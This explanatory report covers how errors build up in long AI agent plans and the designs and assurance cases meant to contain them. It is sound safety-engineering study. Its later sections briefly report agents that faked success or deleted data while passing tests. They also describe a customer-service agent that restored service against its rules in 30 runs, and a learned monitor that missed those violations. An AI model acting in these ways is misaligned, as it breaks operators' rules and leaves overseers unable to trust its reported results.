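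The exclusion doesn't exempt such agents from the trading controls or from other financial law. The three regulators said in April that they would ask banks for information about their use of AI, including agents. In June, The Financial Express reported that the request was still planned. The request would not itself create new rules.

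## Which designs keep errors from ending a long plan?

Some designs make a long plan more likely to succeed because they catch errors early enough to repair them. Others keep people and equipment safe when the plan fails, but don't make it more likely to succeed. An engineer has to know which kind of protection a design gives and what assumptions that protection depends on.

### What a check is worth

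With 99% reliability per step, catching and repairing nine errors in ten raises the success rate of a 100-step plan from 37% to about 90%. In general, for an error rate *ε* per step, a check that catches a share *c* of the errors, and a plan of *H* steps,

chance of success = (1 − *ε*(1 − *c*))^*H*

The gain shrinks when the checker makes the same mistakes as the planner, which is likely if both use the same language model or rely on the same faulty map. Suppose the checker shares half of the planner's errors and always accepts those, but catches nine in ten of the rest. It then catches 45% of all errors, and the plan succeeds 58% of the time.

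| Share of the planner's errors that the checker also makes | Success over 100 steps if it catches 90% of the others | Success if it catches all the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 83% | 90% |
| 50% | 58% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

Adding more checkers does little to catch errors that the checkers tend to make together. Suppose nine models vote on each question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.09% of questions. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a hidden state in which nine voters tend to fail together. Suppose this state occurs on 2% of questions and each voter is then wrong 90% of the time. Even if each voter's overall error rate is still 10%, the majority is wrong on about 2% of all questions, more than 20 times the rate with independent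 errors.

Operators can measure this overlap by giving the models items whose answers are known. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models in this way, on factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. It helps to count wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections, because a bad step gets through when all the checkers accept it, whereas unanimously rejecting a good step only wastes time.

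Checking a plan against outside evidence helps more than getting another opinion. *DIANOIA* (2026) distinguishes tasks by how they can be checked. A complete set of tests can settle whether a program works, but many open-ended questions have no outside check.

### How often should a system replan?

Replanning from fresh observations keeps prediction errors from building up, but each observation and each new plan takes time. Suppose a check takes as much effort as one step and finds every error since the last check, and the system can then go back and redo all the steps since that check. If each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step plan takes, on average, the effort of about 202 steps with a check after every step, 122 with a check after every ten, and 276 with a check only at the end.

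Checking roughly every √(*b*/*ε*) steps takes the least work, where *b* is the effort of a check measured in steps and *ε* is the error rate per step. Here that interval is ten steps. A system that made a tenth as many errors should check about a third as often. The calculation doesn't apply to steps that the system can't redo.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of language-model agent on questions that require a chain of look-ups. One agent chose each look-up after seeing the previous result. The other wrote a complete plan and replanned only when a look-up failed. Across four models and five sets of questions, neither was consistently more accurate, but the agent with the complete plan generally processed a third to half as much text.

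Looking at every result sometimes lowered accuracy. On one set of questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 85% correctly with a complete plan and 69% step by step. It repeated an identical look-up on 29% of the questions when working step by step, compared with 2% with a complete plan. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out all the remaining steps encourages a model to change its approach instead of retrying the same call. On another set, Alibaba's Qwen3 did better step by step, scoring 62% compared with 52% with a complete plan.

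In these tests a failed look-up was easy to detect because it returned nothing useful. An inspection robot gets no such signal when its position estimate is half a metre out. The questions also didn't change while the agent worked, whereas a robot in a busy corridor has to keep checking for changes. Otani and colleagues accept that step-by-step planning may be better in less predictable settings.

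A new plan can also repeat the old mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 34 of them, the system responded to signs of trouble, usually by retrying or replanning, but none of those responses fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the problem, so the agent went wrong again in a slightly different way.

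### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that error correction can keep a very long plan free of errors when the steps are very small. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked language models for the whole list of moves, the models mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed beyond that.

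The new system, called MAKER, uses separate calls to a language model for every move:

1. The model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It doesn't see the rest of the history, so it can't be influenced by a record of its earlier errors.
2. It returns the next move and the position that will result.
3. Software discards answers that are unusually long or in the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning.
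4. The software keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It passes the winning position on to the next step.

If each vote is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with one another, then

chance that the right move wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong, accepting a move once it leads by three votes results in about one wrong move in a million, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long plans need few extra votes.

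Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle once, using GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, and a required lead of three votes. On answers of normal length, the model made roughly one error per thousand votes. The system made every move correctly, using more than three million model calls.

The errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Voting lowers accuracy on any step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes yields the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten yields it less than 2% of the time.

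The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every step has one correct answer, software can tell whether two answers match, and the prompt contains a strategy that works. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could also measure the error rate in advance and use it to choose *k*. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program would solve the puzzle too. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out a known method, not whether it can find one. An agent deciding which experiment to run next has no agreed method to follow, and two sensible answers may not match.

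*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) also attributes MAKER's success to small steps combined with cross-checks. It notes that debate between language models needs a different analysis, because the models' arguments can be persuasive but wrong.

MAKER also gets no feedback from outside the model. Each call passes a predicted position to the next, which is safe in a puzzle where a move always has the same result. If a robot arm dropped a disk, all the later votes would start from the wrong position.

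### Letting a model propose and a program check

Checking a plan is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues used this in *LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-Modulo frameworks* (2024). In their design, a language model proposes a complete plan, and a conventional program called a validator steps through it using a formal model of the task. For each action, it checks whether the necessary conditions hold and then updates the state. If the plan has the inspection robot enter the compressor room before taking the gas reading, the validator reports the faulty step and the language model tries again. In a related design, the language model only translates the request into formal terms, and a classical planner finds the plan.

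Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of delivery problems within 15 rounds of feedback from the validator. It solved only about 10% of the block problems when their familiar names were disguised. The validator could reject bad plans in each case, but the language model still had to propose a good one. Newer models would probably need fewer attempts.

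A validator can show only that a plan is correct according to the formal model. If the formal model leaves out a hazard such as a wet grating, the validator will approve a route across it. The check can also lose its value if the language model that wrote the plan writes the formal model too, since the same misunderstanding may then affect both.

Open-ended work may lack a formal model, and developers often use language models as checkers instead. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which several agents searched for a proof of an unsolved mathematical problem. A proof needed unanimous approval, and the software treated a check that failed to run as a rejection, so one technical fault could cause a good proof to be rejected. The system also saved its verifier's criticisms for later attempts. Some of the criticisms were mistaken, and there was no known answer to correct them.

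### Keeping the system safe when the plan fails

Runtime assurance can keep a system safe even when its plan is wrong. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but hasn't been fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly, and a switch between them. The switch must hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. A car, for example, must start braking while it still has room to stop.

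One way to choose that moment is *model predictive shielding*, which Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Before each action, the software predicts the state the action will lead to. It then simulates a backup policy, such as full braking, from that state. If the backup would bring the system safely to rest within *N* steps, the state is *recoverable* and the software allows the action. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

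Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second towards the edge of a shaft 2.5 metres away. It chooses an action every half second, and it needs one metre to stop. If it continues for half a second, it will be 1.5 metres from the edge and still able to stop, so the shield allows this. Another half second would leave only 0.5 metres, so the shield brakes instead, and the robot stops half a metre from the edge.

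If the robot starts in a recoverable state, it always stays in one, because the shield allows only actions that keep it there. The shield has to predict only far enough ahead for the backup to finish, whether the plan has ten steps or a thousand, which makes shielding attractive for long plans.

However, a robot whose backup only brakes may never reach its destination, because it will stop in front of every obstacle, even one it could safely go around. Banerjee and colleagues replaced the fixed backup with a short-range planner that searches for a recovery that also makes progress, passing only through recoverable states. On 13 simulated tasks, the shield intervened 76% less often than under the standard method, and the system earned 29% more reward after training. The computing required grows exponentially with how far ahead the recovery planner searches.

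The safety proof assumes that the prediction is exact and that engineers have defined every unsafe state. A shield designed only to prevent collisions would let the robot drain the battery it needs to get home. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, it may already be too late for the shield to prevent a collision.

### Acting on assumptions only when mistakes are reversible

Planners have to balance the danger of acting without checks against the delay of checking everything before every action. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a planner that requires more evidence before irreversible actions than before others.

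In one example, a robot is repairing a power unit at an unoccupied lunar base. A module in the unit has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare doesn't work. A second unit, which is switched on, has working modules, but pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The robot needs approval from Earth to do this, a reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

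A language model proposes actions, and separate software determines whether the robot may carry them out. The software marks each relevant fact as true, false or undecided, using only measurements and trusted initial information, such as surveyed locations. Neither the inventory nor the language model's output can change these marks. After an action, sensor measurements confirm each intended effect, refute it or leave it undecided.

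The software allows a reversible action unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. For example, the robot can reach for a spare where the inventory lists it, and it loses only a little time if the slot is empty. After a failure, the robot may not rely on the same guess again until it has measured the fact. The software allows an irreversible action only if every precondition is known to be true. If any are undecided, it looks for the quickest set of measurements that can settle the undecided ones before their deadlines. If no such set exists, the robot stops in what the researchers call a *certified hold*.

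Approval from Earth is another precondition, and only a request to Earth can settle it. Huang and colleagues call this method asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR) and prove three theorems about it.

Under the safety theorem, the robot never takes an irreversible action whose precondition is false, however bad the language model or the inventory is. The theorem assumes that conclusive measurements are correct and that actions change only what their descriptions list. Anything that can change by itself, such as a circuit breaker, must be included in the equipment readings that the robot takes before every action, and must not change between the reading and the action.

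The cost theorem gives the minimum time that any equally safe method must spend settling the undecided facts before an irreversible action, if the method decides using only the time and the marked facts. AKR's measurements take exactly this long unless some ordinary action could have revealed a fact in less time. The theorem also shows when a hold is unavoidable, provided that the robot can measure, without a deadline, every fact other than Earth's approval.

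The completion theorem states that every run eventually ends with the goal confirmed or in a certified hold. It needs much stronger assumptions than the safety theorem, which holds for any planner. The planner must find a valid plan whenever a short enough one exists, which nobody can guarantee of a language model. Such a plan must always exist until the run ends, and each action must have some chance of succeeding and of giving a clear result.

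Huang and colleagues compared AKR with two older rules for acting on uncertain facts. An action is hazardous here if it is irreversible and at least one of its preconditions is false.

| Rule | Before a reversible action | Before an irreversible action | Simulated trials with a hazardous action | Median time relative to the fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | Assume | Assume | 7% | 1.13 |
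| K-replanner | Verify | Verify | None | 1.50 |
| AKR | Assume, once per guess | Verify | None | 1.10 |

The researchers tested each rule in 21,000 simplified trials with correct observations, varying how often the planner and the inventory were wrong. The result for AKR mostly shows that the software implements the theorem correctly, since the theorem already rules out hazardous actions under those conditions. The trials are more informative about FF-Replan. Nearly all its hazardous actions came from facts that nobody had settled. Only 12 of the 2,033 trials with a hazardous action involved a false inventory entry, so a more accurate inventory would have done little to make the rule safe.

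The more realistic evidence comes from a physics simulation in which the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash controlled a rover. In 58 runs under AKR, the software received 23 proposals for irreversible actions with undecided preconditions. The researchers had inserted four of them, and the language model produced the other 19 during normal work. The software blocked each one until measurements had established whether its preconditions held. Under FF-Replan, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of the eight, it released cargo over an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up.

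AKR completed 20 of 21 runs with unforeseen faults or obstacles. Two conventional systems with procedures written in advance completed none of those missions, although engineers could fix most of the failures once they knew about them. On routine deliveries, the conventional systems took under eight minutes, compared with 20 for AKR. AKR's time would have been longer, but the researchers stopped the mission clock during its language model's planning calls, which took a median of 12 minutes per run.

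Safety depends on the sensors. In the rover simulation, 0.72% of sensor readings were wrong. The simplified trials produced no hazardous actions at sensor error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. But those errors were independent of one another. If low sunlight made a camera misread every label in the same way, a second reading would confirm the first mistake. Huang and colleagues list correlated visual errors among the problems still to study.

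The method also relies on a correct list of irreversible actions. The software classed picking up and placing objects as reversible, but the rover dropped something in 10 of 196 attempts. In five AKR runs, the dropped item ended up where the rover couldn't retrieve it, and the mission failed. None of these failures counted as a hazardous action. An action that is normally reversible can become irreversible if it fails, and the acting rule checks only whether the action's preconditions hold.

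### When should a person approve the next step?

A person helps most when they have time to think and information that the planner lacks. Before Perseverance's AI-planned drives, JPL's engineers could study ground-level pictures that the AI model had not seen. But the remote assistant helping a Waymo car misidentified a school bus and gave the car a wrong answer to act on.

Communication delay can make it impossible to get approval in time. In the lunar simulation, a reply from Earth takes 308.5 seconds, and in most missions Earth sets after 925 seconds. A robot that waited for each reply before sending the next request could get only two answers in that time. The median AKR run included 24 physical actions, so getting approval for them one at a time would have taken more than two hours in total. In one run, the language model proposed its request 107 seconds too late for a reply, and the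 robot went straight into a certified hold.

A checkpoint also works only if the system has to wait for the answer. In all but one of 28,000 simplified trials of the module repair, the robot under FF-Replan removed the module before Earth had replied. Earth would have refused in about half of those trials.

It is harder to ensure that a reviewer pays attention than to make a system wait for approval. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after about half an hour. If one request in 500 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.8% of the time, so a high rate of correct approvals doesn't show that the review was careful. An operator could test reviewers by inserting known mistakes, and could ask them to review fewer decisions. AKR sent a request to Earth in only three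 of its 48 standard runs, each time for an approval that the mission required.

### Which errors would these measures reach?

Wang and colleagues also judged which measures could have detected and corrected the error behind each of their 95 failed runs. More than one measure could apply to a run.

| Measure | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
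| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops runs that make no progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Automatic tests | 21% |

Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

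These estimates cover the errors each measure had a chance to catch, not how many it would have caught. If the judge caught nine in ten of the errors it had a chance to catch, it would catch about two-thirds of all errors. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with any of the measures in place. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents took no action that affected a shared or outside system, so the study provides almost no evidence about shields or controls on irreversible actions.

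They also found a fault outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A checker that reviews only the agents' work would miss this. The harness needs its own safe fallback, such as reporting that the run has failed.

The table compares the main designs.

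| Design | What it assumes | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning from observations | Observations reveal the error, and the new plan drops the false belief | The task | Time and computing for each new plan |
| Tiny steps with voting | A known method, answers that software can compare, and mostly independent errors | The task | Several model calls per step |
| Language model with a validator | An accurate formal model of the task | The task, and safety where the model includes it | Work to build the model, and repeated proposals |
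| Simplex or predictive shielding | Accurate short-range prediction and a fallback within reach | Safety | Stops and detours that can block the task |
| Verification before irreversible actions (AKR) | Correct measurements and a complete list of irreversible actions | Safety; the task too if the planner is good enough | Extra measurements, and holds when a fact can't be settled |
| Human approval | Enough time, attention and independent information | Safety and the task | Delay and staff time |

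## How can an assurance case account for accuracy that depends on the horizon?

An assurance case can make the horizon part of its claim. The developer states how many dependent steps the system may take before an independent check of its work, and gives evidence for plans of that length. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains more generally that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit.

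### Why one pass rate is not enough

Suppose an agent has a per-step reliability of 99.6%. It completes 96% of ten-step tasks and 67% of 100-step tasks. On a test made up of these two kinds of task, it scores 93% if nine-tenths are ten-step tasks and 82% if half are. A laboratory could not tell from either score alone that the agent will complete only about 30% of the laboratory's 300-step procedures.

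A pass rate can also count harmful runs as successes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In some runs that passed the tests, the agent had deleted data, corrupted a system or faked its success.

The rate alone doesn't show how much evidence there is either. Passing 19 of 20 tasks and passing 1,900 of 2,000 both give 95%, but at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as 78% in the small test and 94% in the large one.

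### A claim that includes the horizon

A more useful claim has this form:

*For tasks of type D, with at most H dependent steps between independent checks, the chance of a harmful failure is below x, with confidence c.*

For the inspection robot, *D* might be night patrols of a mapped plant with dry floors, with *H* = 40 steps, *x* = 1 in 1,000 and *c* = 95%. Each part needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | A common mistake |
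|---|---|---|
| Type of task (*D*) | Records showing that the test tasks resemble the real ones | Testing on dry floors and working on wet ones |
| Steps between checks (*H*) | Test runs of at least that length, and a rule for counting steps | Extrapolating from short runs |
| Independent checks | The share of deliberately planted errors that the check catches | Using a checker that relies on the planner's own map |
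| Harmful failure | A hazard analysis, and a review of whole runs | Scoring only the final result |
| Chance of failure (*x*) | Enough test runs, or a proof with stated assumptions | Giving an average that hides a dangerous situation |
| Confidence (*c*) | The number of independent runs, and any prior evidence used | Counting repeats of one task as independent |

The limit *x* applies to a single stretch of up to *H* steps. A robot that makes one 40-step patrol a night, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful failure on each patrol, has a 31% chance of at least one such failure in a year. The assurance case must therefore also state how often the system will run.

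Even a low *x* doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Phil Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that overall failure rates leave out concerns such as negligent driving and risk transferred from one group to another. For example, a robot taxi could injure fewer people in total but more pedestrians.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If a system fails on a share *x* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent runs are all free of failure is (1 − *x*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *x* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

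(1 − *x*)^*n* = 0.05, so *x* ≈ 3/*n*

If engineers run 3,000 ten-step tasks without a failure, they can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 per run, or about 1 in 10,000 per step. If the per-step rate stays constant, up to 9.5% of 1,000-step plans could still fail. If it becomes ten times as high after step 100, about 60% could fail, and the ten-step tests could not detect the increase.

To show directly that no more than 1 in 1,000 long plans fail, the engineers need about 3,000 runs of the full 1,000 steps without a failure, which is three million steps of testing instead of 30,000.

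If an independent check every ten steps restores the conditions in which the short tests began, a 1,000-step job becomes 100 stretches of a kind that the engineers have tested. The upper limit on the chance of failure is still 9.5%, but it no longer depends on a guess about untested steps.

Engineers can also set an upper limit on the chance of error at each step and add up these limits, as *AI Harness* (2026) does. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of any error over 1,000 steps is at most 10%, even if errors are not independent. Over 10,000 steps, the sum reaches 100% and the limit is useless. Each step's limit must also hold whatever happened earlier in the run, and ten-step tests can't show that it does at step 500.

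Each failure during testing increases the number of runs needed to support the claim. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, 4,700 with one and 6,300 with two. Runs from before a fault was fixed can't be included in the count, because they tested a different program.

A system that meets the claim can also fail the test. A system that fails on 1 in 3,000 runs has a third of the failure rate the claim allows, but only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000.

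The runs must also be independent. Xiaowei Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a telephone company, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. No run broke the rule of at most one tool call per message. Treating all 456 runs as independent gives an upper limit of 0.66% on the rate of violations. Attempts at the same task are likely to have the same outcome, so Huang counts the 114 tasks instead, which raises the limit to 2.6%.

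### The limits of testing

Testing can support a claim of 1 in 1,000 for many robots, but not the much lower failure rates that aviation requires. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing. If its failure rate is constant, then

chance of lasting another *s* hours = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

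After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A tester with no other evidence would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of running a billion more.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They estimated that testing software against this target would take about ten billion hours. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 114 years.

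They add in a footnote that testing is even harder if the chance of failure changes during a mission, because testers would have to put the system into a state typical of each point in the mission and test it there. Long plans whose errors accumulate have this problem.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make decisions infrequently but can be tested quickly. A system that makes ten decisions a second would need over a million years of testing, but one that makes a single decision a day would need about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. The exception might apply to a fund or a laboratory planner, which also makes decisions infrequently, but each test must also determine whether the decision was right, and a simulated market or chemical reaction may give the wrong answer.

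Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet of autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of US drivers in 2013. With 100 cars driving day and night, this would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 are close to the lower figure, but the company changed its software many times over those miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own.

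Reliability figures may still be useful despite these results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

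### What can prior evidence add?

Developers usually know more about a system than its test results show. They may have used a similar planner for years or proved part of the design correct. Bayesian statistics combines such prior evidence with test results, but the resulting estimate can depend heavily on what the prior evidence rules out.

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a planner fails on only 1 in 10,000 runs, and otherwise expects it to fail on 1 in 100. After 300 clean runs, the developer can be 99.4% sure that the planner has the lower failure rate. But if the higher rate is 1 in 900, slightly above a limit of 1 in 1,000, the same 300 runs raise the developer's confidence only from 90% to 92%, because a planner with that higher rate would usually pass 300 runs too.

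*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method for cases where an expert can give only partial information, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Strong prior evidence can reduce the required testing to a practical amount, according to *Safety Case Templates*. But in an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) with 43 deaths during testing, the cautious method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods.

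A developer's record with earlier products usually adds little to an assurance case. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, someone with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the new product falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the earlier ones.

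Experts' confidence in the claim also limits what it can support. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and says nothing about the other 5%. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, and the overall chance of failure is 5.1%. Test results make that worst case implausible, but the assurance case has to explain why.

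Using results from short runs as prior evidence for a longer plan assumes that the hazard doesn't rise. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask developers to list such simplifying assumptions and show that each is true enough for the decision. This one may be true enough for a robot that measures its position at every station, but not for an agent that works from a growing record of its own mistakes.

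### Evidence from whole runs

A complete record of a run, or *trajectory*, can reveal harm that the final score misses. In 32 of the telephone-company runs, the agent saw that a customer's contract had ended. The rules forbade restoring service in that case, but the agent restored it in 30 of those runs, and the benchmark scored 22 of the 30 as successes.

Huang added checking methods one at a time and counted the runs flagged by at least one of them. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 of the 456 runs. Adding a program that checked written rules raised the total to 391. A check on whether the agent's own information supported its actions raised it to 401, and a learned early-warning monitor raised it to 407. The monitor, which had learned from the benchmark's scores, caught none of the 30 forbidden restorations. No method flagged the other 49 runs, but they may still have contained violations.

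A low failure rate on the benchmark therefore doesn't limit how often an agent breaks the rules. Huang shows that developers have to add a second term:

chance of a violation ≤ chance of a failing score + chance of a violation that the score misses

Repeating the benchmark measures only the first term. A software gate that blocks forbidden actions before they happen can give stronger evidence. When Huang replayed the 30 restorations through such a gate, the gate rejected all of them. Blocking is guaranteed only if every relevant action passes through the gate, and the replay didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. A gate also can't make an agent perform a step it has left out, such as a test after a repair.

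Huang's framework includes a *risk contract*, which states with a given confidence that the chance of a violation is at most a given value. The value and the confidence correspond to *x* and *c* in the claim with a horizon. The telephone-company runs couldn't support such a contract for the rules as a whole, partly because the benchmark doesn't represent the mix of tasks a real company would receive. Huang doesn't list the horizon as a separate term, but a developer could include it when defining which runs the contract covers.

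Trajectories can also show when a run first went wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs can identify how the hazard changes within a task, but time-horizon curves can't. The first mistake is hard to find, though. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to judge recorded runs, even the best found it in fewer than a third. The researchers report that a much smaller model they trained for the purpose did far better.

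There is also less evidence about later steps in a run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that only runs that survive to a given step provide data on the hazard there. If 1% of runs fail at each step, 3,000 runs leave about 147 at step 300. With a hazard of 1 in 10,000, about 2,700 of the 3,000 reach step 1,000. But even if none of them fails at that step, the 95% upper confidence limit on the hazard there, using that step's data alone, is about 1 in 900. To detect a small rise in the hazard, engineers have to combine results from many neighbouring steps.

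Researchers disagree about how correlated errors affect long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) states that positively correlated errors make failure exponentially more likely than independent ones. *Uncertainty Quantification* concludes that reliability can be higher than the overall step error rates suggest, as for the robot whose errors all fell on nights with a broken sensor. This is right if the overall error rate at each step stays the same. *Beyond pass@1* may be describing a hazard that rises during a run, which makes long tasks less reliable. Its formula can't hold for very long tasks, where it gives a probability above 100%.

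Developers can use similar statistics to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. Here, unlike in a reliability argument, the cautious assumption is that the hazard (the agent's risk of failing at each step) falls during the task, because the agent is then more likely to finish than a constant hazard would suggest.

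### How wide must a safe margin be?

A planner also needs to know how wrong its predictions might be. *Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a margin with a known chance of being wide enough. Engineers record *n* trips, compare the predicted and actual positions of, say, a pedestrian two seconds ahead, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of 1 − *α*, the margin is the error with this rank:

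(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

On a new trip, the error falls within the margin with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. This requires the new trip to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that the joint probability distribution of all the trips doesn't depend on their order. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

That margin covers one step of the prediction. Suppose a whole 20-step path needs 95% coverage. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the chances of a miss at each step. Dividing the allowed 5% by 20 leaves 0.25% per step, so each margin must have 99.75% coverage.

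| Length of path | Coverage needed at each step | Fewest recorded trips | Margin if errors follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 95% | 19 | 1.96 standard deviations |
| 20 steps | 99.75% | 399 | 3.02 standard deviations |
| 1,000 steps | 99.995% | 19,999 | 4.06 standard deviations |

The standard deviation usually grows with distance too, so the margins at the far end can be very wide. A robot may then find no path that avoids all of them.

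Alternatively, engineers can give each trip a single score. They divide the error at each step by its typical size at that step, estimated from separate data, and keep the largest result. A 95% margin for this score covers the whole path and needs as few as 19 trips. The margin stays near 1.96 standard deviations if errors at all 20 steps rise and fall together, but returns to about 3.02 if they are independent.

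Replanning also helps, because the vehicle rarely has to use the widest margins at the end of the path. The guarantee for the trip must still cover every step the vehicle takes.

Coverage can fail when conditions change. A margin calibrated on dry days may be too narrow in rain, and pedestrians may behave differently once they have seen how a robot moves. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that widens the margin after a miss and narrows it after a success. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target even if conditions change. But the misses may still cluster, perhaps during one storm, so the method doesn't guarantee that any particular trip is safe.

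Conformal coverage is also an average over the sets of trips that engineers might have recorded. With 999 recorded trips, a margin equal to the largest score misses on average 1 new trip in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, the engineers need 2,995 trips, which is also the number of clean runs they would need to show a failure rate below that level.

### Proving what a system can reach

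*Reachability analysis* calculates, step by step, every state that a system could enter from its possible starting states, given limits that engineers specify on the size of disturbances. If none of the states it could enter within *H* steps is unsafe, no disturbance within those limits can make the plan unsafe in that time.

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide drives down the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide, which leaves 0.7 metres on each side. Its initial position may be wrong by 0.1 metres, and each step can add another 0.02 metres of error. After 30 steps the possible error reaches 0.7 metres, so a proof that the robot avoids the walls covers at most 30 steps. If the robot measures its position to within 0.1 metres every ten steps, the error never exceeds 0.3 metres and the proof holds for a corridor of any length.

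Calculating the set of reachable states takes a lot of computation for complicated systems. Software often replaces this set with a simpler, slightly larger one, and the excess can build up until the analysis shows a collision that couldn't happen. Large neural networks are especially hard to analyse.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. *AI Harness* argues that a worst-case proof with correct assumptions is stronger evidence than a low observed failure rate. But if the engineers forget that floors can be wet, the proof gives no probability for a skid. If they know how often an assumption fails, they can include that rate in *x*. An assumption that fails no more than once in 10,000 steps adds at most 0.3% over 30 steps.

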